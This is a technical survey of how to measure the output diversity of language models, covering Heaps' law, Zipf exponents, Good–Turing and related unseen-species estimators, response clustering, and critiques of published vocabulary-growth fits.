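# Estimating the output diversity of language models with Heaps' law, species-sampling estimators and damped repetition models

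## Samples, types and what counts as a new phrasing

A large language model continues text by drawing each piece at random, so a user who sends the same prompt many times gets many different responses, along with a growing number of repeats. The model's output diversity is the variety among these responses. It matters when people want many answers instead of one, as in brainstorming or fiction. Researchers study it partly because the training that makes a model a good assistant tends to reduce it.

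Most of the mathematics for measuring how quickly new material runs out is older than language models. Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct words in a text grows with its length. Ecologists use species-sampling estimators to judge how many species a survey has missed. These estimate the number of unseen items from the items seen only once or twice. In damped repetition models, an item becomes more likely each time it appears, by an amount that grows more slowly once the item is very common. All three methods use counts, so their results depend on what one chooses to count.

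### A thousand requests for a joke

*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023) reports an early version of the basic experiment. Between January and March 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten wordings of the request and a new conversation each time. Some responses contained more than one joke, which brought the total to 1,008. Of these, 348 were distinct as exact strings, and 128 were distinct after the researchers removed opening remarks and standardized the line breaks. When they grouped different tellings of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008. A joke about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field appeared 140 times, and the four most common jokes made up half the collection. Thirteen of the 25 appeared fewer than 20 times each, and a few jokes outside the 25 appeared only once.

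Both the repeats and the rarities result from how a model generates text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. (Linguists also use "token" for one appearance of a word, which this report calls an "occurrence".) At each step the model assigns a probability to every token on the list, draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the response.

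Two settings change the probabilities before the draw. Temperature, T, sharpens or flattens them by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Take three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At T = 0.5 these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, explains that the most probable token is always chosen at T = 0. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. With p = 0.9 the example loses its third token, so any response that needed that token at that point becomes impossible. Users of commercial services cannot always be sure which temperature applies, because providers do not apply the requested value uniformly, as *The One-Word Census* (2026) notes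 in a comparison of 105 models.

If every request goes to the same model, with the same prompt and settings, in a fresh conversation, the responses are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one fixed distribution and none affects another. Jentzsch and Kersting's samples were close to i.i.d., but they used ten wordings of the prompt, and a commercial service may change its model over three months.

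A weaker condition than independence, called exchangeability, is often enough. Draws are exchangeable if any reordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two models and then takes every response from the chosen one. The responses are exchangeable because their order carries no information. They are not independent, because the first few reveal which model is answering and so change what to expect next. Lists written in a single conversation usually aren't even exchangeable. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, had GPT-4 generate around 1,200 product ideas while all the earlier ideas stayed in its input, so the probabilities for idea 501 depended on the 500 ideas before it.

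### From responses to counts

A type is a distinct item, and an occurrence is one appearance of it. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten responses to the prompt "Tell me a funny joke" from a model fine-tuned with the ordinary training objective. The table gives D(n), the number of types among the first n responses, under three rules for counting two responses as the same type: they have identical characters, they tell the same joke, or they belong to the same family of jokes, which merges the two chicken jokes.

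| n | Response | D(n), strings | D(n), jokes | D(n), families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists and atoms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Scientists and atoms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Chicken at a séance, laid out as Q and A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Chicken at a séance, ending in a full stop | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Scientists and atoms | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Chicken at a séance, ending in an exclamation mark | 4 | 2 | 2 |
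| 7 | Same string as the sixth | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Bear with no teeth | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | Chicken crossing a playground | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | Fish hitting a wall | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The accumulation curve plots D(n) against n. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports such curves for samples of up to 1,000 answers.

The frequency count f1 is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, f2 is the number that have appeared exactly twice, and so on. For the ten strings, f1 = 5, f2 = 1 and f3 = 1. For the jokes, f1 = 3, f3 = 1 and f4 = 1. The frequency counts add up to D(n), and the products of each count and its frequency add up to n, which is useful for checking the arithmetic.

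A rank-frequency plot of the same data sorts the types from most common to rarest and plots each type's frequency against its rank, usually with both axes logarithmic. If frequency falls as a power of rank, the points on logarithmic axes lie on a straight line, and the steepness of that line is the Zipf exponent, α. The few types at the left are the head and the many rare ones at the right are the tail. In the ChatGPT collection, the five most common jokes appeared 140, 122, 121, 119 and 79 times. With α = 1 and the same top count, the second joke would have appeared about 70 times. The head of this collection is therefore flatter than that power law, but five counts are weak evidence about the distribution.

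Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few types even though many others would be acceptable. The model can still produce rare types. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) found both heavy reuse of stock words and a long tail of rare ones in 1.13 million generated poems.

### The novelty rate

The quantity of interest is the novelty rate, also known as the missing mass: the probability that the next occurrence is a type not yet seen. Suppose the draws are i.i.d. and type i has probability pᵢ. The chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected novelty rate after n draws is

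U(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

and the expected number of distinct types is

E[D(n)] = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

The second expression increases by exactly U(n) from n to n + 1, so the novelty rate is the slope of the expected accumulation curve. Common types stop contributing to U(n) almost at once, while a type with probability 1 in 10,000 contributes for thousands of draws. How fast the rate falls therefore depends on the rare types.

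The pᵢ are unknown, but the novelty rate can be estimated from the frequency counts. A response in the sample would have been new had it come last only if its type appears exactly once. The fraction of such responses, f1/n, is the Good–Turing estimate of the novelty rate. For the ten responses in the joke example, it is 0.5 when types are strings, 0.3 when they are jokes and 0.2 when they are families.

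The novelty rate, the number of possible outputs and the evenness of their distribution are different quantities that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, model A gives one response 90% of the time and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over 1,000 rare ones, while model B has 20 equally likely responses. After one draw, the next response is new with probability 0.95 for B and 0.19 for A. The two rates are equal after about 45 draws. After 100, A's novelty rate is 0.099 and B's is 0.006, so A's is nearly 17 times as high although B's distribution is far more even.

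If A spreads its 10% over a million rare responses instead of 1,000, the number of possible outputs rises about a thousandfold, but the novelty rate after 100 draws rises only from 0.099 to 0.100. We can learn a good deal about the next draw from a sample of that size, but almost nothing about the total number of possible outputs. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) therefore treats missing mass and the number of unseen types as separate targets when it tests estimators on Shakespeare and on Google's word counts. A flattening curve is also weak evidence about the total, because discovery can slow before every type has been seen (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026).

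Evenness can also change while the number of observed types stays the same. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment that asked a model to name the single best album at three temperatures. Only two albums appeared. The more common album's share fell from 90% at T = 0.8 to 82% at T = 2.0, and entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, rose from 0.469 to 0.680 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of types, which is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. It rose from 1.38 to 1.60. A third album with a very small probability could have been missing from the sample, so the experiment doesn't establish how many albums the model could name.

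### Tokens, words and word sequences

With tokens as the unit, the accumulation curve has to level off, because the list of tokens is fixed before training and D(n) can't exceed its length. Suppose the list has 50,000 entries and the early part of a curve fits D(n) = 10 n^0.7, the kind of power law that Heaps' law proposes. After about 190,000 tokens, which is fewer than a thousand responses of 200 tokens each, the formula predicts more distinct tokens than exist. In practice the curve bends well before it reaches the limit, because many tokens belong to other languages or to computer code and rarely appear in an English joke.

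The number of distinct words has no such ceiling, since a model can join tokens into words that no dictionary lists. Matthews and Hamilton found "unrelentless" in 20 poems by Qwen models. The count also keeps growing with sample size in ordinary text. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 44,019 distinct word forms in a sample of 758,171 word occurrences from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and 713,028 in 82 million occurrences.

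Those figures also show why the ratio of distinct words to all words, a popular measure of lexical diversity, is hard to use. It is 5.8% in the smaller sample and 0.9% in the larger, although both come from the same source. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) likewise reports that as model answers get longer, the ratio falls and the vocabulary grows. One remedy is to compare samples at equal n, as Jiang and colleagues did for several text generators at 705,115 word occurrences. They expected 37,384 distinct forms from one sampler of the model RePlaid and 41,763 from another model, LangFlow, while web text gave 42,590.

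A model can keep producing new word sequences after it stops producing new words, so a flat word curve is no evidence that it has run out of new phrasings. For example, a generator that draws words independently from a closed vocabulary of 100 equally likely words will almost certainly have used all 100 after 1,000 words, and can then produce no new ones. But there are 10 billion possible five-word sequences, and the 996 in its output will almost certainly all be different. Most of those billions would never occur in real sentences, which follow grammar and habit, but the direction of the effect is the same.

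Conversely, texts can all be distinct and still add few new phrasings. Jiang and colleagues made 512 variants of a single news-like article by swapping its names and numbers. All 512 are distinct as strings, and new names can bring new words into the collection, but the variants differ at only 38 of their 1,024 token positions. A five-token sequence can be new only if it includes one of those positions, so each variant can contribute at most 190 new sequences out of 1,020.

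Anyone who counts new phrases must also choose what to compare them with. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) measures the share of a response that is not covered by any sequence of 5 to 12 words found in a reference set. This score measures diversity if the reference set is the other responses to the same prompt, and novelty if it is a separate pool of responses from the unmodified model. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares sequences with the model's training data, so a phrase can count as new even if it has already appeared many times in the sample. *The One-Word Census* calls an answer "novel" if no other model gave it. The novelty rate defined above depends only on whether a type has already appeared in the sample.

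Pooling phrases from many responses can also make the Good–Turing estimate of phrase novelty far too low, because phrases inside one response are not independent draws. Jiang and colleagues show this with another construction, in which 512 texts come from 512 different sources and each consists of a passage that restarts after 511 tokens. Almost every phrase in the pool appears at least twice, so f1 and the Good–Turing estimate are both close to zero. Yet the next text, from a new source, would be full of new phrases. Counting the responses that contain a phrase, instead of its total appearances, removes the problem. *One Model, Many Modes* deduplicates phrases within each reference response before counting, and Matthews and Hamilton count the poems in which a word occurs.

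The distinction between variety within a response and variety across responses also matters for published scores. Developers of continuous diffusion models, which generate text by refining numerical representations before decoding them into tokens, commonly report two measures for each output. These are its perplexity under another language model, where lower means more predictable, and its token entropy, which measures how varied its tokens are. Jiang and colleagues copied one selected passage 512 times, creating a collection with no diversity across responses. The copies still scored better than real web text on both measures, with a perplexity of 6.43 compared with 15.14 and a mean token entropy of 5.735 nats compared with 5.443.

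Trained models show a milder version of this. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the mean score of five models from 77.4 to 81.4, so the words within each list became more varied. It also made the lists more alike, cutting the number of distinct words across 40 responses from 296 to 97 on average, out of a possible 400. GPT-5.4 put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at one of the temperatures tested.

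### Whole responses and near-copies

When answers are short, the whole response is the natural unit to count. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) gave models each cue word 100 times and recorded the first associated word. At temperature 1, a Qwen model gave fewer than five distinct answers to each of 490 cues, while a Mistral model gave more than ten to three quarters of them. Counting exact strings works well here because answers with the same content are nearly always spelled the same.

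Counting two responses as the same type only when they match exactly stops working as responses grow. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and the most probable token at every step has a probability of 0.95. Even the most likely response has a probability of only 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. A thousand draws would almost certainly contain no two identical responses, so D(n) would equal n, every type would be a singleton, and the estimated novelty rate would be 1, even though the model has very little freedom at each step.

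Jiang and colleagues deliberately produced the same failure by repeating 64 texts in test sets of 512 and appending a distinct number to each copy. The exact-duplicate rate dropped to zero, although a reader who ignores the numbers still sees only 64 texts. A count of five-word phrases would barely change, because the edit affects only the last few positions. The word count that Jiang and colleagues use elsewhere would not change at all, because it includes only words with at least one letter. Since these texts were edited rather than sampled from a model, they show what a measure can miss but not how often models behave this way. However, harmless variation of this kind is common in real output. Opening remarks and line breaks account for most of the gap between 348 strings and 128 in the ChatGPT jokes.

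### Clusters of meaning

Most people want to count ideas, but different strings can express the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, models asked for a metaphor about time compare it to a river that flows constantly, rushes onward, or carries everyone downstream. To count these responses as one idea, a researcher needs a rule for when two responses mean the same thing.

Meincke and colleagues converted each product idea into a vector and treated two ideas as identical when the cosine similarity of their vectors was 0.8 or more. Two clothing-repair kits with different names scored 0.82, and a heated mug and a desk lamp scored 0.36. Using this rule and assuming a finite pool of ideas, they estimated that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 unique ideas with a basic prompt and 4,700 with a prompt that worked in stages. They acknowledged that a different threshold or a different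 way of making the vectors would change these totals. The number of types may also depend on the order of comparison, because idea X can match Y, and Y can match Z, without X matching Z. NoveltyBench, a test of how many meaningfully different responses a model gives, instead uses a trained classifier to sort responses into groups. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, point out that this classifier is right only 79% of the time.

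A dispute over the time metaphors shows how much the count can depend on the clustering method. *Artificial Hivemind* had reported that the responses of 25 models formed two primary clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 new responses from 15 models and ran several clustering methods on these and on responses to eleven other topics. One method found between 22 and 41 clusters per topic, another between 6 and 17, and a third between 4 and 23. On 2,150 responses that the original researchers had shared, the counts ranged from 4 to 44, and no count from either set of responses is obviously the true number of ideas.

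Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. The labels covered 37 comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses and the next most common comparison in 18.4%. Most of the rare comparisons came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that used only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. The same effective number can come from two types of similar frequency or, as here, from one dominant type and some rare ones, and the two cases have very different novelty rates.

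The most direct evidence on granularity comes from Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. Their types are short prompt fragments that change how well a model does a task, such as "no filler words". For each of five benchmarks, they collected three batches of 60 fragments and grouped them by word overlap. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two fragments share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "No filler words" and "cut all filler words" share two of their five distinct words, which gives an overlap of 0.4.

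Spangher and colleagues then plotted Good–Turing curves, which show f1/n as fragments accumulate, under two merging rules. With the fine rule, which merges fragments that overlap by 0.5 or more, nearly every fragment was its own type and the estimated novelty rate stayed near 1, so the supply of types looked endless. With the coarse rule, which lowers the threshold to 0.25, the same fragments gave falling curves and finite totals. Chao1, a formula that estimates the total number of types from f1 and f2, gave about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, a test of instruction-following. The two example fragments above are two types under the fine rule and one under the coarse rule.

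Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether such a space saturates depends on the granularity and not on the task. The contrast between their two curves supports the role of granularity, but ruling out the task goes a little too far, since HoVer and IFBench differ by a factor of almost three under the same rule. Granularity determines whether the curve saturates within a given sample, but at a fixed granularity the task still affects where it saturates.

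The estimated totals are rough. The fragments arrived in groups, so their order was not exchangeable, and Spangher and colleagues averaged each curve over 150 random orderings. This smooths the curves but does not make the draws independent. For a third benchmark, HotpotQA, the estimated total was 337 with all three batches and ranged from 159 to 498 when they left one batch out. Grouping by word overlap also counts paraphrases as separate types when they use different words, which inflates f1, so the curves are upper bounds on novelty. These are prompt fragments rather than stories or jokes, but the mechanism should carry over to creative responses because merging types never adds singletons, so f1/n can only fall or stay the same.

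Some researchers measure diversity without counting types. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) scores a pool of product ideas by the average similarity between pairs. This needs no rule for when two ideas count as the same, but it gives no accumulation curve. Khoriaty and colleagues feed the responses one after another to a separate language model and record how surprising each is, given the ones before it. If the responses share patterns, the surprise falls as they accumulate. This gives a curve without types, but the result depends on the scoring model. When they compared a synthetic set of coherent responses with a set of scrambled ones, the coherent set had the higher final score with GPT-2 (0.26 against 0.19) but the lower one with the stronger Qwen2.5-3B (0.19 against 0.29).

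## Heaps' law as a curve of new types

Once we have chosen what to count, the simplest formula for an accumulation curve is a power law,

D(n) = C n^β,

where the Heaps exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and C is a prefactor. Gustav Herdan described the relation in 1960, but it usually carries the name of Harold Stanley Heaps, who proposed it in a 1978 book on information retrieval. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope β.

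The slope of the curve on ordinary axes is the novelty rate, which for a power law is βC n^(β−1), or βD/n. Suppose 10,000 occurrences contain 1,000 types and β is 0.6. The novelty rate is then 0.6 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.06, so about one occurrence in 17 is new. Doubling the sample multiplies the number of types by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, and lowers the novelty rate to 0.045. The rate would fall to 0.03, half its original value, at a sample size of about 57,000 occurrences. The rate never reaches zero, which is why the power law in the token example eventually predicted more types than exist.

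The power law also fails at the start of the sample. The first occurrence is always a new type, so a power law that held from there would have C = 1, but the example needs a C of about 4. *Range-Limited Heaps' Law for Functional DNA Words in the Human Genome* (2024), which applies the law to stretches of DNA, notes that all its fitted prefactors exceed 1. The line must therefore bend somewhere between the first occurrence and the range where the law fits.

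### From Zipf's law to Heaps' law

A power law for new types follows from a power law for frequencies if the draws are i.i.d. Let the type of rank r have probability p_r = c r^(−α), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For large n, the formula for the expected number of types simplifies to

E[D(n)] ≈ Σ [1 − exp(−n p_r)].

A common type, with n p_r well above 1, adds almost 1 to this sum. A rare type, with n p_r far below 1, adds only about n p_r. The changeover comes where n p_r = 1, at rank R = (cn)^(1/α). Types more common than this contribute nearly R in total. The rarer ones contribute roughly the sum of c n r^(−α) over all ranks beyond R, which is about R/(α − 1). Both parts are proportional to R and therefore to n^(1/α), so β = 1/α. Replacing the sum with an integral also gives the constant:

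E[D(n)] ≈ Γ(1 − 1/α) (cn)^(1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

With α = 2, for instance, c is about 0.61. After 10,000 draws, R is 78 and the expected number of types is 138. About half of these come from the 78 most common types and the rest from the infinitely many rarer ones. Quadrupling the sample to 40,000 draws doubles the expected number of types to 276, as Heaps' law predicts for β = 0.5.

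The derivation needs α above 1, because otherwise the probabilities of an infinite list can't add up to 1. It also needs the number of types seen to be far below the number possible, N. Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems*, write this condition as n far below N^α. If α is 2 and there are only 1,000 possible types, the power law fails as n approaches a million.

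Word frequencies in ordinary text have a Zipf exponent close to 1, which is where the simple rule works worst. Rosillo-Rodes, Hébert-Dufresne and Dodds (2026), in *Complete asymptotic type-token relationship for growing complex systems*, treat this case without assuming any sampling. They imagine a growing collection whose counts always follow r^(−α) and whose newest type has a count of 1. Adding up the counts gives

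n = D^α (1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … + D^(−α)).

For α above 1, the sum in brackets converges to a constant, and D again grows as n^(1/α). For α = 1, the sum grows as the logarithm of D. Solving the equation gives about 1,290 types after 10,000 occurrences and 84,000 after a million. The average slope between those lengths is 0.91, although 1/α is 1.

Real text departs further from the rule. *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models* (Dębowski, 2025) reports that fitted Heaps exponents are usually about 0.8 for writing and 0.6 for speech, while values of 1/α from rank-frequency plots are often closer to 1.

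Font-Clos and Corral (2014), in *Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems*, offer an explanation. New types come from the rare end of the distribution, where a power law in rank describes the data badly. They start instead from the frequency counts, and assume that the number of types seen exactly k times in the whole text falls as k^(−γ), with γ near 2. The two assumptions agree for common words but not for rare ones. If the words came in random order, the share of the final vocabulary that appears in the first fraction x of the text would be

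1 − Li_γ(1 − x) / Li_γ(1),

where Li_γ(z) is the sum of z^k / k^γ over all whole numbers k from 1. This is not a power law. With γ = 2, the first 1% of a text contains 3.4% of its vocabulary, the first 10% contains 21% and the first half contains 65%. The slope on logarithmic axes is 0.79 between 1% and 10% of the text, but only 0.63 over the second half.

Font-Clos and Corral tested the formula on 28 free e-books from Project Gutenberg, and it closely matched the books' curves. This is surprising because words in a book cluster by topic and scene. But only a word's first appearance adds to the curve, and they found that first appearances are spread almost at random even when later ones are not.

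### Fitting a straight line

The usual way to estimate β is to regress log D(n) on log n. The regression is easy to run, but its error estimates are nearly worthless because the points along the curve are far from independent. D(n) and D(n + 1) differ by at most one type, and if a sample happens to contain many types early on, D(n) stays high for a long time afterward.

*Vocabulary Growth Fundamentals* (Dębowski, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this chance variation. If words arrive independently at random, the variance of the number of types equals the expected number of new types from doubling the sample. In the example with 1,000 types, doubling the sample adds 516, so the standard deviation is about 23. One can estimate the resulting uncertainty in β by resampling large pieces of the data and refitting the curve each time. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian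 language models, does this with shards of its training text and obtains 95% intervals within ±0.012. For model output, it is natural to resample whole responses.

The placement of the points also affects the fit. If someone records D(n) at every n up to a million, 90% of the points lie between 100,000 and a million, and the fit depends almost entirely on them. Spacing the points evenly on the logarithmic axis avoids this.

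Fontanelli and Li (2025), in *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law*, cut *War and Peace* into windows of different lengths and had the opposite imbalance, with far more short windows than long ones. A line through all 10,597 windows had a slope of 0.756. With the same book and counting rule, a line through only the median at each of 12 lengths had a slope of 0.662.

Both fits looked acceptable by the usual standard, adjusted R². The line through the medians scored 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit, but it ran above the data at both ends and below them in the middle. A high R² is weak evidence here because D can never fall as n grows, and almost any rising curve looks fairly straight on logarithmic axes.

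### Allowing for the bend

Fontanelli and Li's remedy is to add a squared term:

ln D = c₀ + a ln n + b (ln n)².

The slope is then a + 2b ln n, which falls with length when b is negative. Across 20 books, with points evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, the median values were a = 1.03 and b = −0.021. The first volume of Pliny's *Natural History*, an encyclopedia whose vocabulary jumps partway through, was an exception because the sign of b depended on the spacing of the points.

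The correction looks small but has a large effect. For *War and Peace*, one of their fits has a = 1.07 and b = −0.024, so the slope is 0.74 at 1,000 words, 0.52 at 100,000 and 0.43 at the end of the novel. A power law extended from 10,000 words with the slope at that point would overestimate the vocabulary of the whole book by nearly half. The quadratic formula is unreliable for much larger samples, because it peaks at about 4.8 billion words and then predicts a shrinking vocabulary, which is impossible.

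Dębowski's 2025 article models the slope itself. For words in random order, the slope at n equals f1/D, the share of types seen exactly once so far, so this share can also be used to estimate β. A power law requires the share to stay constant, but in 14 English texts it fell by about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in length. Of the several formulas Dębowski tried for the decline, the best was usually a logistic curve, an S-shaped fall from 1 toward a lower limit. The average fitting error was 832 for the power law and 9 for the logistic model. The comparison somewhat favored the logistic model, which had three free parameters, while the power law had only one because C was fixed at 1. However, letting C vary would not have allowed the power law to match the falling slope.

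One simplified version of the logistic model is

D(n) = n / [1 + (n/n₀)^(1/3)]³,

which levels off at n₀ types. With n₀ at about 22,000, a value in line with Dębowski's fits, a text of a million words would contain about 10,500 types, less than half of the eventual total. A power law fitted to the same text has no eventual total, and a sample the length of a novel can't settle which is right.

Any formula for the expected number of types also implies expected values for f1, f2 and all the other frequency counts, and none of these can be negative. Dębowski's 2026 survey proves that the logistic model with a lower limit of zero meets this requirement for the relevant range of its parameters. The quadratic formula violates it beyond its peak, where f1 would have to be negative.

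The curve's behavior in very large collections is less clear. Dębowski cites evidence that the share of types seen once falls at first and then rises again, which would bend the curve back upward. This is possibly because large collections also contain typing errors and random strings, which keep adding new types after new ordinary words become rare. But *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts of about 100,000 to a billion words in which the slope never increased with length. Differences in how thoroughly researchers clean their data might explain the conflict, but this is still a conjecture.

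### Why published exponents disagree

Lai, Randhawa and Sheridan (2023), in *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora*, quote typical ranges for English of 0.4 to 0.6 for β and 10 to 100 for C. Many fits to human text fall outside these ranges.

| Human text | Points fitted | β | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | 10,597 windows | 0.756 | Fontanelli and Li |
| *War and Peace* | medians at 12 lengths | 0.662 | Fontanelli and Li |
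| 14 English texts | one smoothed curve per text, C fixed at 1 | 0.73 to 0.81 | Dębowski |
| Books; Wikipedia articles | vocabulary against length across documents | 0.54; 0.74 | Mazzolini and colleagues |
| PubMed abstracts | running total over the collection | 0.638 | Lai and colleagues |

The slope falls with length, and most books are far longer than encyclopedia articles, so we can't conclude from the table that Wikipedia has the richer vocabulary, or that *War and Peace* is less varied than the 14 texts. On the quadratic fit, the slope for *War and Peace* alone falls through most of the range in the table. The prefactor C affects β just as much. A sample with 1,000 types among 10,000 occurrences has β = 0.6 if C is 4, but β = 0.75 if C is fixed at 1.

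A curve for one growing text also differs from a plot with one point per document. Font-Clos and Corral suggest that the few convincing power laws in the literature come from per-document plots. Such a plot needs documents of different lengths, so, as *Neurograf v1* points out, it can't be made from text cut into fixed-size chunks.

Comparisons are most useful when the method stays fixed and only the text changes. Neurograf's developers fitted each source in their training data the same way. They found that vocabulary grew fastest in encyclopedic and curated prose and slowest in legal text, an ordering that is easier to trust than any single fitted value.

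*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) also repeats the 0.4 to 0.6 range in a study that collects ingredients and recipes from language models, but that range describes words in English text and isn't a benchmark for ingredients. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) uses the same symbol, β, to describe the growth of entropy, so the β values it reports, which rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, can't be compared with Heaps exponents.

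With a positive exponent, the Heaps' law formula grows without limit, whatever the data. Treating a positive fitted exponent as evidence that a vocabulary has no limit is therefore another common mistake. *Sekai2* (2026), a paper on a collection of annotated videos, reports 67,358 distinct words among about 39 million in the videos' descriptions, and interprets the fitted exponent of 0.43 as a sign that the vocabulary is still expanding instead of saturating. The novelty rate at the end of the sample describes the collection better than the exponent alone. If the fit holds there, that rate is about 0.0007, or one new word in every 1,350.

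### GPT-Neo and words that occur once

Lai and colleagues describe their study as the first of Heaps' law in text from large language models. They used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an early family of open models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They gave each model the first five words of each of 500,000 biomedical abstracts from PubMed and let it continue to about the original length. After lowercasing the text and removing punctuation, they counted distinct words as the documents accumulated.

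| Text | All words, millions | Distinct words | Words seen once | Words seen at least twice | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 71.6 | 810,829 | 420,951 | 389,878 | 0.638 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 64.1 | 1,834,958 | 1,482,751 | 352,207 | 0.792 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66.6 | 1,292,574 | 968,553 | 324,021 | 0.732 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 64.6 | 1,213,606 | 904,344 | 309,262 | 0.723 |

The output of all three models has a larger vocabulary than the human abstracts, and it grows faster. The difference comes entirely from words that occur once. These make up 52% of the distinct words in the human abstracts and 81% in the output of the smallest model, where many of them are not recognizable words. The human abstracts have the most words that occur at least twice, and the largest model's output has the fewest. The generated collections are 7 to 10% shorter, but that explains only part of this gap.

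Lai and colleagues conclude that generated text obeys Heaps' law and that larger models come closer to the human curve. They base the first conclusion on straight-looking plots and correlations above 0.998, which could hide substantial curvature. The three exponents are consistent with the second, but most of the change lies between the two smaller models, and the exponents of the two larger ones differ by only 0.009. The published error bounds of 0.0001 or less can't show whether that difference is real, because the regression treats successive points as independent. The larger the model, the fewer distinct words it produced, with or without the singletons, although they suggest in the abstract that larger models could reduce repetition and enrich the output.

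The study is now mainly of historical interest. The models are small and old, PubMed abstracts were part of their training data, and Lai and colleagues don't report the sampling temperature. They also drew one continuation per prompt, so the exponents describe vocabulary growth across hundreds of thousands of different prompts rather than how fast a model runs out of new answers to a single prompt.

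Errors and gibberish count as new types in an accumulation curve. The smallest model produced about 1.06 million more singletons than the human authors, or roughly one extra for every 60 words of output. That was enough to more than double the vocabulary.

Such errors raise the exponent, as an invented example shows. Suppose the genuine words in a model's output follow D(n) = 10 n^0.5, and one word in every hundred is a garbled string that never recurs. After 10,000 words there are about 1,000 genuine types and 100 garbled ones, and the slope on logarithmic axes is 0.55. After a million words there are about 10,000 of each, and the slope is 0.75. The novelty rate can never fall below 0.01, however few new genuine words remain. Someone who looked only at the exponent would conclude that the model's vocabulary was unusually rich.

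Deleting every word that occurs only once would remove the garbled strings but also real words that are rare, and more than half of the distinct words in the human abstracts occurred only once. It is safer to read a random sample of the singletons and estimate what share are real words.

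## Estimating the outputs not yet seen

Singletons also carry much of the information about what a sample has missed. Statisticians have used this to build a family of estimators, many for ecologists who wanted to know how many species they had not yet caught.

One invented sample illustrates all of them. A user sends the same prompt to a model 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation, and sorts the responses into D = 250 types. Of these, 120 appear once, 40 twice, 20 three times, 12 four times, 8 five times and 6 six times. The remaining 44 types account for 616 responses, or 14 each on average.

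*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) treats the novelty rate and the total number of types as extreme cases of one problem, predicting how many new types a further sample will reveal. The answer is the novelty rate if the sample is a single response, and the number of types still unseen if it is infinitely large. Predictions become less reliable as the further sample grows.

The estimators assume that the draws are i.i.d. Most of the derivations also approximate the number of times each type appears with a Poisson distribution. A type with probability p then has an expected count of λ = np in n draws, and it appears exactly k times with probability e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

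### The next response

The Good–Turing estimate of the novelty rate is f1/n, or 0.12 for this sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. The estimate works for any distribution because each type contributes exactly n times as much to the expected number of singletons as it does to the novelty rate. A type contributes λe^(−λ) to the expected number of singletons. It contributes pe^(−λ) to the novelty rate, because it has to be absent from the sample and then appear in the next draw.

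Without the Poisson approximation, f1/n is slightly biased, because its expected value is the expected novelty rate after n − 1 draws rather than n. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that this bias is at most 1/n, which is 0.001 here. Chance variation causes much larger errors. Under the Poisson approximation, the mean squared error of f1/n is the expected value of (f1 + 2f2)/n². For the invented sample, this gives a standard error of about 0.014, so the novelty rate probably lies between 0.09 and 0.15.

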